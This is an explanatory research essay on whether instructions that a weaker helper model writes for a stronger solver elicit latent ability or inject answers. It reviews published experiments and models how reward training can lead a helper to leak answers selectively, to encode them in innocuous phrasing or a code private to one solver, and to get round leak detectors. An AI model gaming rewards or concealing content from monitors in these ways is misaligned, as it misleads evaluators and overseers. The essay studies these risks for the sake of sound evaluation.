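# Telling elicitation from injected knowledge when a weak model instructs a stronger one

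## A weak model that writes instructions for a stronger one

A language model may solve a problem it previously failed, with no change to its weights, when a formula, a warning or a plan for solving the problem is added to the prompt. People first wrote these additions by hand and later began using other language models to write them. In some recent experiments, the model that writes the instructions is much weaker than the one that receives them. *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to instruct a 7-billion-parameter model and attributes the gains to "latent capabilities" in the larger model. The instructions may have elicited those capabilities, or they may have supplied the answers or something close to them, and the score rises in both cases.

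Here, the helper is the weaker model, which writes the instructions, and the solver is the stronger one, which gives the final answer. Papers also call them teacher and student, or advisor and student. In each round, the helper reads an item, such as a mathematics problem, and writes an instruction of anywhere from a few words to a page. The solver reads the item and the instruction together and writes an answer, which a checker compares with the correct one. Experimenters judge the instruction only by how well the solver does with it. To find the gain, they also run the solver on the same items without instructions and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy with them.

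Some experiments use a fixed instruction, which stays the same for every item of a task. Others use per-item instructions, which the helper writes after reading each item. A fixed instruction is written before anyone has seen the item, so it cannot contain the answer, but it can contain general advice, facts about the subject, or a trick that works on this particular test. A per-item instruction can contain all of these as well as the answer.

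### Elicitation and injection

Suppose a solver gets 40% of a problem set right by itself and 70% with the helper's instructions. The gain is elicitation if it comes from ability or knowledge that the solver already had but did not use unaided. For example, the solver may tend to rush, and the instructions may slow it down. The gain is injection if it comes from content that the helper supplied and the solver lacked.

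The crudest kind of injected content is the answer to the item. Another kind is a fact that the solver still has to apply, such as the income limit in a tax rule or the meaning of a word in a little-documented language. A third is a shortcut, a task-specific rule that yields the right output without the ability the task is meant to test. If the longest option on a multiple-choice biology test is usually correct, the instruction "pick the longest option" will raise the score of a solver that knows no biology. Using a fixed instruction doesn't rule out injection, because a shortcut fits into a fixed instruction as easily as into one written for each item.

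Real instructions mix elicitation with injected knowledge. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write short "abstractions" for another. They define an abstraction as a description of procedural and factual knowledge about a problem, and their examples include techniques, lemmas and warnings about common pitfalls. They count an abstraction as good if the solver is more accurate when it reads it. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from elicitation or from injected knowledge.

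### One problem, four instructions

Take this problem: for how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 is n²⁰ − 4n divisible by 7?

The answer is 28. If n is a multiple of 7, both terms are divisible by 7, so all 14 multiples of 7 up to 100 count. If n is not a multiple of 7, then n⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 7, by Fermat's little theorem. Since n²⁰ = (n⁶)³ · n², it leaves the same remainder as n², so n counts when 7 divides n² − 4n = n(n − 4). This happens when n leaves remainder 4, which gives another 14 values (4, 11, 18, ..., 95). A solver that forgets the multiples of 7 will answer 14.

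A helper might write any of these:

- "Check each case separately."
- "Use Fermat's little theorem: if 7 does not divide n, then n⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7."
- "For n not divisible by 7, write n²⁰ as (n⁶)³ · n². The expression becomes n² − 4n, so n must leave remainder 4."
- "The answer is 28."

"The answer is 28" is clearly injection, since a solver that cannot multiply could copy it. "Check each case separately" is mostly elicitation, since any competent solver can split a problem into cases. But it also gives the solver a little information. Because the helper picked this advice for this problem over other general advice, the solver can infer that there is a case that is easy to miss.

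The theorem is harder to classify because it depends on what the solver already knows. Naming Fermat's little theorem reminds a solver that can recite it on request of something it knew, but gives a new fact to a solver that has never seen it, although that solver could also manage without the theorem by trying the seven possible remainders one at a time. The worked substitution completes about half of the solution. It gives some protection against a slip to a solver that gets this algebra right nine times in ten, but it gives the difficult part of the solution to one that always gets the algebra wrong. Both solvers still have work to do, and a careless one could follow the substitution perfectly and still answer 14.

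Experiments with partial solutions show the same mixture. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) introduced 151 three-part mathematics problems, in which each part builds on the earlier ones, and tested eight models on the third part under five conditions. A correct solution to the first part raised accuracy by 5.5% on average, and a correct solution to the second raised it by 8.0%. Solutions to both parts from a stronger model, some of them wrong, helped more than a correct solution to either part alone, and human-written solutions to both helped most. Even with the human-written solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved only about 30% of the final parts. The hints clearly injected knowledge, since they supplied true results specific to the problem, but the last step still required an ability that this model mostly lacked. When it succeeded, both the hints and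 its own ability contributed.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of help more finely in *Off-Context GRPO*. They took mathematics problems that a model nearly always fails and put a growing portion of the reference solution into the prompt. The success rate rose from 0.091 with none of the solution to 0.790 with all of it. Because the amount of help can vary continuously, there is no natural point where elicitation stops and injection begins. Somewhat surprisingly, the model still failed about a fifth of the time when given the whole solution.

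People who design hints tend to forbid only the final answer. The prompt in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks for three levels of hint, from a bare pointer to the key concept up to "substantial guidance", and forbids the final answer at every level. *HintMR* (2026) has a similar rule for hints that suggest concepts, transformations or next actions. The scale in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) goes further, from a short recipe for the next claim to a full derivation of the step on which the solver is stuck. A ban on the final answer would exclude "The answer is 28" but allow the other three instructions. Such a ban may be fine for teaching, but it is too weak for deciding where a gain came from, because the substitution can supply most of a solution without containing the number 28.

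### A working definition

A more useful definition counts a gain as elicitation to the extent that it would remain if the instruction contained no item-specific information that the solver lacked. When every item gets the same instruction, the definition should refer to task-specific information instead, so that gains from shortcuts and facts that help across the whole test don't count as elicitation either.

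The words "to the extent" make this a fraction. Let A₀ be the solver's accuracy alone, A₁ its accuracy with the helper's instructions, and A₂ its accuracy with instructions from which someone has removed everything specific that the solver lacked. The elicited share of the gain is

(A₂ − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀).

If A₀ = 40%, A₁ = 70% and A₂ = 55%, half of the gain is elicitation. A₀ and A₁ are easy to measure, but A₂ is difficult because it requires knowing what the solver lacked, and unaided scores are a poor guide to that. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from identical scores.

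*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition works tolerably for broad capabilities, which must show up across many reworded queries and prompts, but it is circular when applied to a single item. If the right answer is 28, the prompt "The answer is 28" brings out that answer, so the ability would count as latent even though the prompt supplied it.

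Agrawal and colleagues come closer with a rule they use in training. For each correct response that a model wrote with guidance, they compare the probability that the model would write it from the bare problem with the probability that it would write it with the guidance. The ratio of the first to the second determines how much credit the response gets. They illustrate this with the inequality |a · b| ≤ ‖a‖ ‖b‖. They argue that a model given the light hint "consider ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0" gets nearly full credit if it works out the rest, because it might well have written the same proof anyway. It gets very little if it was given the whole chain of inequalities and copied it out.

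This makes sense as a training rule, since the model will have no hints later on. As a definition of injection, it is flawed because it ignores the content of the guidance. They prove that the ratio, averaged over the guided successes, equals p/q, where p is the success rate without guidance and q is the rate with it. If a solver succeeds in 1% of attempts alone and in 80% after reading "Check each case separately", its guided successes keep on average one eightieth of their credit. They would keep the same fraction if the hint had been "The answer is 28" and had raised the success rate equally. By this measure, nearly every hint that let a solver succeed on an item it almost always failed alone would count as injection, however little the hint contained. The working definition looks at content for that reason.

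Hints about strategy are hard to classify. Suppose the solver knows Fermat's little theorem and can apply it without error, but doesn't think of it for this problem. The helper names the theorem and the solver succeeds. On a lenient reading, the solver lacked nothing, since it could already carry out every step of the solution. On a strict reading, it lacked the knowledge that this theorem fits this problem, and the helper supplied it. The strict reading matters because spotting the right tool is often most of the difficulty in competition mathematics, so a test that supplies the tool is easier. A reasonable compromise is to let the solver try the problem many times unaided. If it finds the strategy in some of those attempts, the helper has made a rare choice common, which can fairly be called elicitation. If it never does in hundreds of attempts, the case for injection is stronger, though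 the line between "rare" and "never" depends on how many attempts the experimenter can run.

Probably no definition will settle the cases that remain unclear. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, which measures how much information must be added to a pretrained model for it to reach a given score. They found that 151 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the model's size, could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. They declined to name a size below which an adaptation only surfaces what the model already contains, because they saw no principled way to choose one. Size would not sort the four instructions either, since the number 28 is shorter than the advice to check each case.

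### Why the difference matters

The helper's knowledge limits how much injection can help. If the helper passes on answers, the solver can gain only on items that the helper gets right and the solver gets wrong. The limit is looser if the helper passes on facts, since a strong solver may do more with a fact than the helper could, but the helper can still pass on only the facts it knows. This matters most to people who worry about overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak overseer who can only inject knowledge can give such a system little help, and less as the system improves, while one who can elicit might still be useful.

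The claim that weak supervision can elicit strong capabilities goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that used small models as stand-ins for human overseers. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned (trained further) a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, set the ceiling. They measured the "performance gap recovered", which is the large model's improvement over its weak supervisor divided by the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that favours confident predictions. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task of scoring chatbot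 replies. The researchers reasoned that a supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". They also cautioned that future models may be better at imitating their overseers' errors, and that today's models have already seen humans perform these tasks in their training text, which may make the ability artificially easy to elicit. In this experiment, the weak labels changed the strong model's weights, and the strong model was then tested with only the question in its prompt. A helper's instruction leaves the weights unchanged but is in the prompt while the solver answers, so the solver can copy from it. The 2023 result is therefore a reason to think that elicitation by instruction is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular gain came from elicitation.

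If a helper's instructions contain part of the solution, an evaluator who credits the score to the solver alone will overstate what it can do. An evaluator who mistakes elicitation for injection will instead underestimate how easily others could get the same performance. Donoway and colleagues, writing about fine-tuning, note that an actor with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computing power, whereas the barrier to teaching an absent one is higher and more predictable.

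A company that runs helper and solver together as one product can mostly ignore whether the helper elicits knowledge or injects it. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained helpers to pass on individual users' undisclosed preferences, such as how long a review each user wanted. Injection was the whole purpose, because the solver had no other way to learn those preferences.

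## How reward training shapes what the helper writes

Helpers usually learn to write instructions by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually produces more of the kind that scored well. Ge and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues both use a version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). At each step, the helper writes a group of different instructions for the same item, and a checker scores the solver's answer with each one. An instruction with reward r then gets the value

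(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and the procedure changes the helper's weights to make instructions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

The reward depends only on the solver's answer. If "The answer is 28" and "Check each case separately" both lead the solver to answer 28, they earn the same reward. If stating the answer works nine times in ten and the advice works six times in ten, the helper learns to state the answer. Ge and colleagues define the reward as the solver's average score with the instructions minus its average over ten unaided attempts, so a positive reward means an improvement. Subtracting the unaided score doesn't favour elicitation, because it lowers every reward in the group by the same amount, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

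### When stating the answer pays

The helper normally has to work out the answer for itself, and it may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the helper's answer is right, s the probability that the solver is right unaided, and f the probability that the solver adopts an answer it finds in the instructions. Suppose that a solver that doesn't adopt the answer does as well as it would have done alone. Its accuracy is then fp + (1 − f)s, and the change from its unaided accuracy is

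fp + (1 − f)s − s = f(p − s).

If advice without an answer would raise the solver's accuracy by d, stating the answer earns more reward whenever f(p − s) is greater than d.

If p = 0.75, s = 0.30 and f = 0.9, stating the answer adds 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.405, which raises the solver's accuracy from 30% to 70.5%. Even advice that doubled the solver's accuracy to 60% would earn the helper less reward than stating the answer.

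In that example the helper is better at the task than the solver. If the helper is worse, p − s is negative and stating every answer lowers the reward. But a helper can be worse on average and still be better on some items, perhaps because its training covered one topic unusually well:

| Items | Share of test | p | s | Change from stating the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper's strong topic | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.63 |
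| Everything else | 80% | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| All items | 100% | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.234 |

This helper answers 34% of the test correctly, and the solver answers 60%. If the helper stated every answer, the solver's accuracy would fall by 23.4 points. If it states answers only on its strong topic, the solver's accuracy rises by 12.6 points (0.2 × 0.63), to 72.6%. Training therefore rewards stating answers on that topic and discourages it elsewhere. Someone reading ten instructions at random would find only about two that state an answer, and might take them for accidents.

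To leak selectively, the helper needs some sign of which items the solver will fail, and such signs exist. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter helper to write hints for larger models that answer questions about images. Before training it, they tested whether a small classifier could predict the larger models' errors from the helper's internal state and its confidence in its own answers. Given one question that a larger model would fail and one it would get right, the classifier ranked the first as riskier about 80% of the time.

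The formula f(p − s) assumes that the solver's decision to adopt an answer is independent of whether either model is right. Under that assumption, the formula holds however much the two models' errors overlap, because p − s equals a − b, where a is the probability that the helper is right where the solver would have been wrong, and b is the probability of the reverse.

The assumption about adoption is less safe, because a solver can often check an answer more easily than it can find one. Suppose the solver adopts helpful answers with probability f₁ and harmful ones with probability f₀, so that the change in accuracy is f₁a − f₀b. If the helper is right 30% of the time, the solver is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, then a = 0.12 and b = 0.42. If the solver adopts both kinds of answer with probability 0.9, stating answers lowers accuracy by 27 points. If it adopts 90%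 of the helpful answers and only 20% of the harmful ones, stating answers raises accuracy by 10.8 − 8.4 = 2.4 points. So a helper half as accurate as the solver can earn a small reward by stating its answer to every item, if the solver is good at rejecting wrong ones.

### Other ways for knowledge to enter

The derivation treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. A helper sees the same training items many times. Asawa and colleagues trained a helper for tax calculations on 75 examples for 40 passes. Even a helper that never sees the correct answers can learn them over repeated passes by putting guesses into its instructions and being rewarded for the right ones. Once it has memorised an answer, p is 1 for that item, and stating the answer adds f(1 − s), or 0.63 with the first example's values of f and s. There is no sign that the tax helper did this. Testing on new items keeps memorised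 answers out of the final score, but a helper that learned to state answers in training may still state its guesses on the test.

Reward training can also add facts to the helper's advice. In Asawa and colleagues' experiment with review lengths, the helper learned each user's preference only from a score for how closely the review matched it. One user, Matei, wanted ten words. Before training, the helper recommended 500 to 600 words for his review of *Frankenstein*. After training, it recommended about 8 to 10 and added the example "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The example has 11 words and would have earned a solver that copied it 0.91 out of 1, so the helper had passed on a nearly finished answer as well as the preference. Asawa and colleagues give a similar account of their experiment on translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, where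 they think the advice filled gaps in the knowledge of the solver, GPT-4o mini.

Some helpers are trained on hints written with access to the correct answer. Hou and colleagues began by having GPT-5 write hints for their training questions, giving it the correct answer and the reasons for it, along with the solver's own answer and reasoning. A second GPT-5 call edited each hint to remove direct leaks, and the solver then tried the question again. They repeated this for up to three rounds and trained the helper to imitate only the hints after which the solver answered correctly. A subtle leak that gets past the editor will probably produce a correct answer more reliably than advice that doesn't reveal the answer, so this filter is more likely to keep it. At test time the helper doesn't have the correct answer, but it can still write hints in the same leaky form, using its own guess instead.

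A helper can also learn phrases that work because of one solver's quirks. For example, a solver might pick the last option more often after the advice "read every option to the end". If the helper's own answer is the last option, it can write this sentence to steer the solver there. To a human reader it looks like ordinary advice, but it carries the answer. Nobody has to set up this code in advance, since training will reinforce any phrase that works. Asawa and colleagues found that their helpers' advice improved other solvers too, but they report the largest gains for the solver used in training, because the advice had become tailored to it. This tailoring may be no more than a preference for certain wording, but we would also expect a private code to help the training solver most.

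### Earlier designs that injected on purpose

Researchers trained small models to prompt other models before anyone framed the matter as elicitation, and they mostly meant to supply content. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, trained a model with 0.77 billion parameters to write a statement of relevant knowledge for each multiple-choice question about common sense. It first imitated statements from a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, and then learned by reinforcement from a fixed question-answering model of its own size. Let m be this solver's score for the correct option minus its highest score for any wrong option. The reward was

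½ [tanh(m with the statement) − tanh(m without it)],

which is close to +1 when the statement turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one, and close to −1 in the reverse case.

The statements raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 60.4% on five benchmarks the helper had trained on. Three expert annotators then judged a sample and found 64% of the statements factually correct and 25% incorrect. The paper's examples of good statements show that knowledge can easily give away the answer. One riddle asks what "causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers", with garlic among the options, and the helper wrote "Garlic is a strong-smelling food." The statement is true and relevant, and the annotators counted it as helpful, but it also names the correct option. The solver might have chosen garlic just because the word appeared.

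*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper whose training target contained part of the answer. For news summaries, the helper learned to list keywords that ChatGPT should include. Its first training examples were keywords from human-written reference summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the overlap between ChatGPT's summary and the reference, with an extra 1 for each keyword found in the reference and a penalty of 0.2 for each one that wasn't. Training on 4,000 articles raised ChatGPT's scores on the standard measures of overlap by one or two points. ChatGPT could already summarise news well, but it lacked information about which points these reference writers tended to choose. The helper had learned to predict those choices from the article, so the gain came largely from injected knowledge.

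SuperICL goes furthest in this direction, since its small model passes on a predicted label and its confidence in that label. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced SuperICL, fine-tunes the small model on the whole training set, far more than fits into a large model's prompt. In the terms used above, the label is a stated answer, and the confidence helps the solver adopt it when p is high and ignore it when p is low. This is clearly injected knowledge rather than elicitation. A helper trained only on the solver's success could learn to pass on answers and confidence in much the same way, but in ordinary sentences, which would make the injected knowledge harder to recognise.

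### A helper that is given the solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter helper, the "Reinforcement-Learned Teacher", to read a problem with its correct solution and write an explanation connecting the two. The explanations then served as training text for other models. Since p is 1 for a helper that is given the solution, a reward based only on the solver's success would make stating the solution the best strategy on every problem.

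Their reward therefore has two parts. The success term measures how probable the correct solution is to a student model that has read the problem and the explanation. It is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens (the words or word fragments that the model handles), plus a small weight α times the lowest one. Cetin and colleagues point out that this term alone would reward an explanation that merely repeated the solution. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At each token of the explanation, it compares the predictions of the helper, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty is the average divergence plus α times the largest one, and

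reward = success term − λ × penalty, with λ = 3 and α = 0.01.

If the explanation of the divisibility problem opens with "The answer is 28," the helper gives that number a high probability and the student gives it a low one, so the divergence at that token is large. If the same number comes at the end of a full derivation, the student also gives it a high probability, and the divergence is close to zero. The penalty therefore discourages unexplained jumps but still allows an explanation to contain the whole solution. This suits training material, where the student should learn every step, but it would not keep answers out of instructions that a solver reads during a test.

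Even an unexplained jump may incur only a small penalty. If the helper is nearly certain of a token to which the student gives a probability of 1%, the divergence there is about 4.6. In a 1,000-token explanation, that adds 0.0046 to the average and at most 0.046 through the largest-divergence term, for a total penalty of about 0.15 after multiplying by 3. The jump offsets this penalty if it makes each token of the solution about 16% more probable. The penalty also applies to legitimate hints to which the student gives a low probability, such as the name of a theorem that it has learned but rarely uses.

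Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on these explanations raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 53.2% to 73.2%. Training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, for the same problems gave 71.5%. The advantage is small. On one test, a competition with 30 problems and one attempt at each, it is a single problem. The students answered without any explanation in the prompt, so they could not have copied a stated answer. They may still have learned new methods from the solutions, and the scores are not enough to distinguish that from elicitation.

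### Countermeasures in training

A more direct leakage penalty subtracts an amount c from the reward whenever a detector finds the answer in the instruction. If the detector catches a share q of the leaks, stating the answer gives a higher expected reward than advice only when f(p − s) − cq is greater than d. In the first example, with advice worth d = 0.10, c has to exceed 0.305 to deter leaking if the detector is perfect, and 0.61 if it catches half the leaks. But q is unlikely to stay constant during training. If the detector searches for "28", training rewards the helper for writing "twice fourteen", and if the detector learns to catch that, for writing something more roundabout. A low rate of detected leaks at the end of training may therefore mean that the helper stopped leaking, or that it learned to leak in ways the detector misses.

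Liu et al. and Li et al. used a different penalty, which grows as the helper drifts from the model it was before reinforcement learning. This keeps the text fluent and makes strange coded phrases less likely. But if the earlier model already stated answers, the penalty does not discourage the helper from writing a fluent sentence like "The answer is 28."

Another option is to restrict the format. Hou and colleagues allow one to three short items per hint, at least one of which must contrast two plausible alternatives without indicating which is right. This prevents a hint from only stating the answer. But if a question has four options and the contrast always includes the correct one, a solver that guesses between the two named options will be right half the time instead of a quarter. Li and colleagues also restricted the format, to keyword lists, and these carried exactly the content that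 the reference-based reward favored.

Hou and colleagues average the reward over three solvers from different companies to discourage hints that exploit one solver's quirks. For each solver, a hint earns +1 if it corrects a wrong answer, 0 if a right answer stays right, −0.5 if a wrong answer stays wrong, and −1 if it makes a right answer wrong. Suppose all three solvers fail a question unaided. A phrase that works on only one of them earns (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0, whereas guidance that works on all three earns 1. Averaging is a good defence against private codes, but it gives no protection against hints that state the correct answer in ordinary English, because those also work on all three solvers.

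The sizes of these rewards also make a confident guess more attractive than it would be under a reward for accuracy alone. Correcting a wrong answer moves the reward from −0.5 to +1, a gain of 1.5, while spoiling a right one lowers it by only 1. Suppose the solver gets half of some kind of question right, its errors are independent of the helper's, and it adopts right and wrong guesses equally often. Stating a guess then raises the expected reward if the helper is right more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% under the accuracy reward. Hou and colleagues had considered a penalty of −1 for answers that stay wrong, which would raise the gain from a correction to 2. They rejected it because the helper became more assertive on hard questions, and the habit spread to questions that the solvers had been getting right.

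Tests on unfamiliar tasks and solvers can show what the helper learned about its training set. On four benchmarks that *Rainier* had not trained on, its statements raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 39.6% to 41.5%, compared with 5.3 points on the familiar ones. Imitating GPT-3 accounted for 1.1 of those points and reinforcement learning for 0.8, compared with 3.4 from reinforcement learning on the familiar benchmarks. Much of what *Rainier* learned from the reward was apparently specific to the familiar benchmarks. The statements also helped four other question-answering models, so they probably did not rely on one solver's quirks. Fairly weak solvers gained the most, as f(p − s) would predict, although weak solvers also leave more room for elicitation.

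Cetin and colleagues used their helper on an unfamiliar arithmetic puzzle called countdown without retraining it. A model fine-tuned on the helper's explanations did better than one trained directly on the puzzle by reinforcement learning. But the helper was given the solution to every puzzle, so this is evidence that its skill at explaining carried over, not that it could solve the puzzles. When a helper has to find the answer itself, good results on new tasks and with new solvers rule out memorised answers and private codes, but the helper may still be solving the new items and telling the solver what it found.

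## What the helper can do by itself

The most direct way to find out whether a helper could be passing on answers is to test it alone on the items the solver will face. The share it gets right is the helper-alone accuracy. A helper that can answer only 5% of the items can add at most 5 percentage points to the solver's score by stating answers. If the helper can answer 75%, stated answers could explain a very large gain, so the experiment needs further controls.

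The test has to bring out as much of the helper's ability as possible. If it misses some, the helper can still use that ability when it writes instructions, and the case for elicitation will look stronger than it is.

### Size is a poor guide

Parameter count can be a misleading guide to a model's ability, although papers often call a helper weak because it has fewer parameters than the solver. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general chat model, solved 25.1% of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a newer model of the same size that specialises in mathematics, solved 75.8%. It also beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model more than forty times its size, which solved 65.7%. On GSM8K, the Llama model was ahead by 94.1% to 84.8%, so which model is stronger depends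 on the test.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared 16 models from six families and found that a model's family could matter as much as its size, and sometimes more. Within a family, larger models scored higher fairly reliably on knowledge tests, but less consistently on reasoning tests. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data and design. Still, they suggest that a small helper may know far fewer facts than the solver but reason almost as well, which makes parameter count an especially poor guide to the helper's ability in mathematics.

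### Reasoning, repeated attempts and training

A helper can work through a problem while it writes an instruction, so a fair test of what it can do alone must also let it reason in writing. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* trained simple classifiers to read the correct option from a model's internal state after the model had read a multiple-choice question but before it had written anything. On two factual tests, the classifiers did clearly better than always guessing the most common option. On two reasoning tests, they did barely better for two of the three models and only moderately better for the third. An immediate answer may therefore reveal most of what a helper knows on a factual test but much less of what it can do in mathematics.

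Asking for written reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 of the 16 models, but it lowered Gemma-7B's reasoning and knowledge scores. Experimenters should therefore test the helper with and without written reasoning and use the higher score. They should also give it any tools it had while writing instructions. With a Python interpreter, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved from 75.8% to 79.9% on MATH, and from 38.1% to 49.2% on a set of olympiad problems.

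One attempt per item can also understate what the helper knows. When the Qwen team drew eight answers to each MATH problem and took the most common one, the same model's score rose from 75.8% to 80.3%. When a separate model chose the most promising of the eight, it rose to 83.9%. That second figure is also a lower limit on pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, because the chooser can pick a correct answer only if there is one. To estimate pass@k for an item, experimenters draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

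pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A helper that is right in 2 of 10 attempts has a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Pass@k matters here because reinforcement learning can turn an occasional right answer into a regular one. But pass@k overstates what a helper can pass on in a single instruction, since the helper may not know which of its answers is right. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of 90%. The accuracy of the helper's majority answer is a better estimate of what it could reliably state, while pass@k is more relevant if the helper lists several candidates and leaves the solver to choose.

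Experimenters also need to test the helper before and after training. The earlier score shows what it could already do, and the later one includes whatever it learned from the reward. If its accuracy rises on the training items but not on new ones, it has probably memorised answers. If it rises on both, the helper has become a better solver. However, a model that has spent thousands of steps writing instructions may respond to a request for an answer with another instruction, and would then score low even on questions it could answer. A few worked question-and-answer pairs in the prompt may fix this. Where they don't, the score from before training is safer to use.

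### Weak-to-Strong Transfer

Ge and colleagues' claim for their method, Weak-to-Strong Transfer, depends on the helper being the weaker model. They point out that if it were stronger, one could use its answers instead of the solver's. They describe their helpers as "strictly weaker" but don't report how many of the test problems the helpers could solve.

The mathematics helper was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the specialised model described above. It wrote instructions for three solvers: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a larger model of the same series, and two older general chat models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B-it. The helper's reward was the solver's improvement over its unaided average. For example, if the solver was right in three of ten attempts alone and eight of ten with the instructions, the reward was 0.5.

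Ge and colleagues compared the trained helper with four alternatives. In one, they prompted the solver directly with worked examples and a request to reason step by step. In the other three, they gave it instructions from the untrained helper, GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The trained helper did best in every case except with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The researchers report improvements of 45% on GSM8K, 98% on MATH-500 (a selection of 500 MATH problems) and 134% on HH-RLHF (a dataset for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless).

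Published scores give a rough idea of how well each model could do the mathematics alone. The Qwen scores come from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page gives 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 77.4% and 28.2%, respectively, and *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) gives 76.0% on GSM8K. For Gemma-7B-it, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) gives 33% on 100 GSM8K questions in the original experiment and 31% in a rerun on the same questions. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives 13.6% on MATH for "Gemma 7B" but doesn't specify whether this is the chat version.

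| Model | Role | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Helper | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Solver | 95.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Solver | 76.0–79.6% | 28.2–30.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Solver | 31–33% | about 14% (version uncertain) |

The "weak" helper was the better solver in two of the three pairs. It beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct by about 46 points on MATH and 5 to 9 points on GSM8K, and it beat Gemma-7B-it by more than 50 points on GSM8K and probably by about 60 on MATH. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was stronger than the helper. Some models had worked examples in their prompts and others didn't, so the 5-point lead on GSM8K might disappear if every model were prompted the same way. The leads on MATH are much too large for the difference in prompts to explain.

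The size of the headline gain also suggests that it came from the solvers that were weaker than their helper. A 98% improvement nearly doubles accuracy, so a solver can achieve it only if it starts below about 50.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's published score is 83.6%, and from there even a perfect score would be an improvement of only 20%. If the 98% is an average over several solvers, the weaker ones must have improved by even more to offset such small gains. Ge and colleagues' unaided scores may differ from the published ones, but this model would have had to start about 33 points lower for its accuracy to nearly double.

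The helper could have produced a gain of this size by stating answers in its instructions. Suppose Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 30% of the problems alone and adopts the helper's answer on a random 64% of them. Its accuracy would rise by 0.64 × (75.8 − 30) = 29.3 points, a relative gain of 98%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment doesn't rule it out, because Ge and colleagues don't report checking the instructions for answers.

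The paper does argue that writing instructions is a different skill from solving problems. GPT-4o-mini's instructions slightly lowered scores on GSM8K and HH-RLHF, and the untrained helpers' instructions did not bring the improvement that the trained helpers' did. This is good evidence that a capable helper isn't enough. But neither GPT-4o-mini nor the untrained helpers had been rewarded for the solver's success. Training may have taught the helper to give better advice or to include its answer more often, and either would produce this pattern.

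The mathematics helper's earlier training makes the second possibility plausible. The Qwen team had already trained its mathematics chat models to write full solutions, with a reward that ranked every correct final answer above every incorrect one. When someone asks such a model for instructions, it may well start solving the problem instead.

Ge and colleagues also don't describe a split between training and test items, so it is unclear whether the helper could have memorised test answers. Even the standard split would leave some risk. While cleaning their own training data, the Qwen team found that many problems in the MATH training set closely resembled test problems. One training problem is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9. A helper that had memorised the sum would only have to divide it by 9. The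 Qwen team removed such problems from the data they used, but anyone who trains a helper on the original set has to remove them again.

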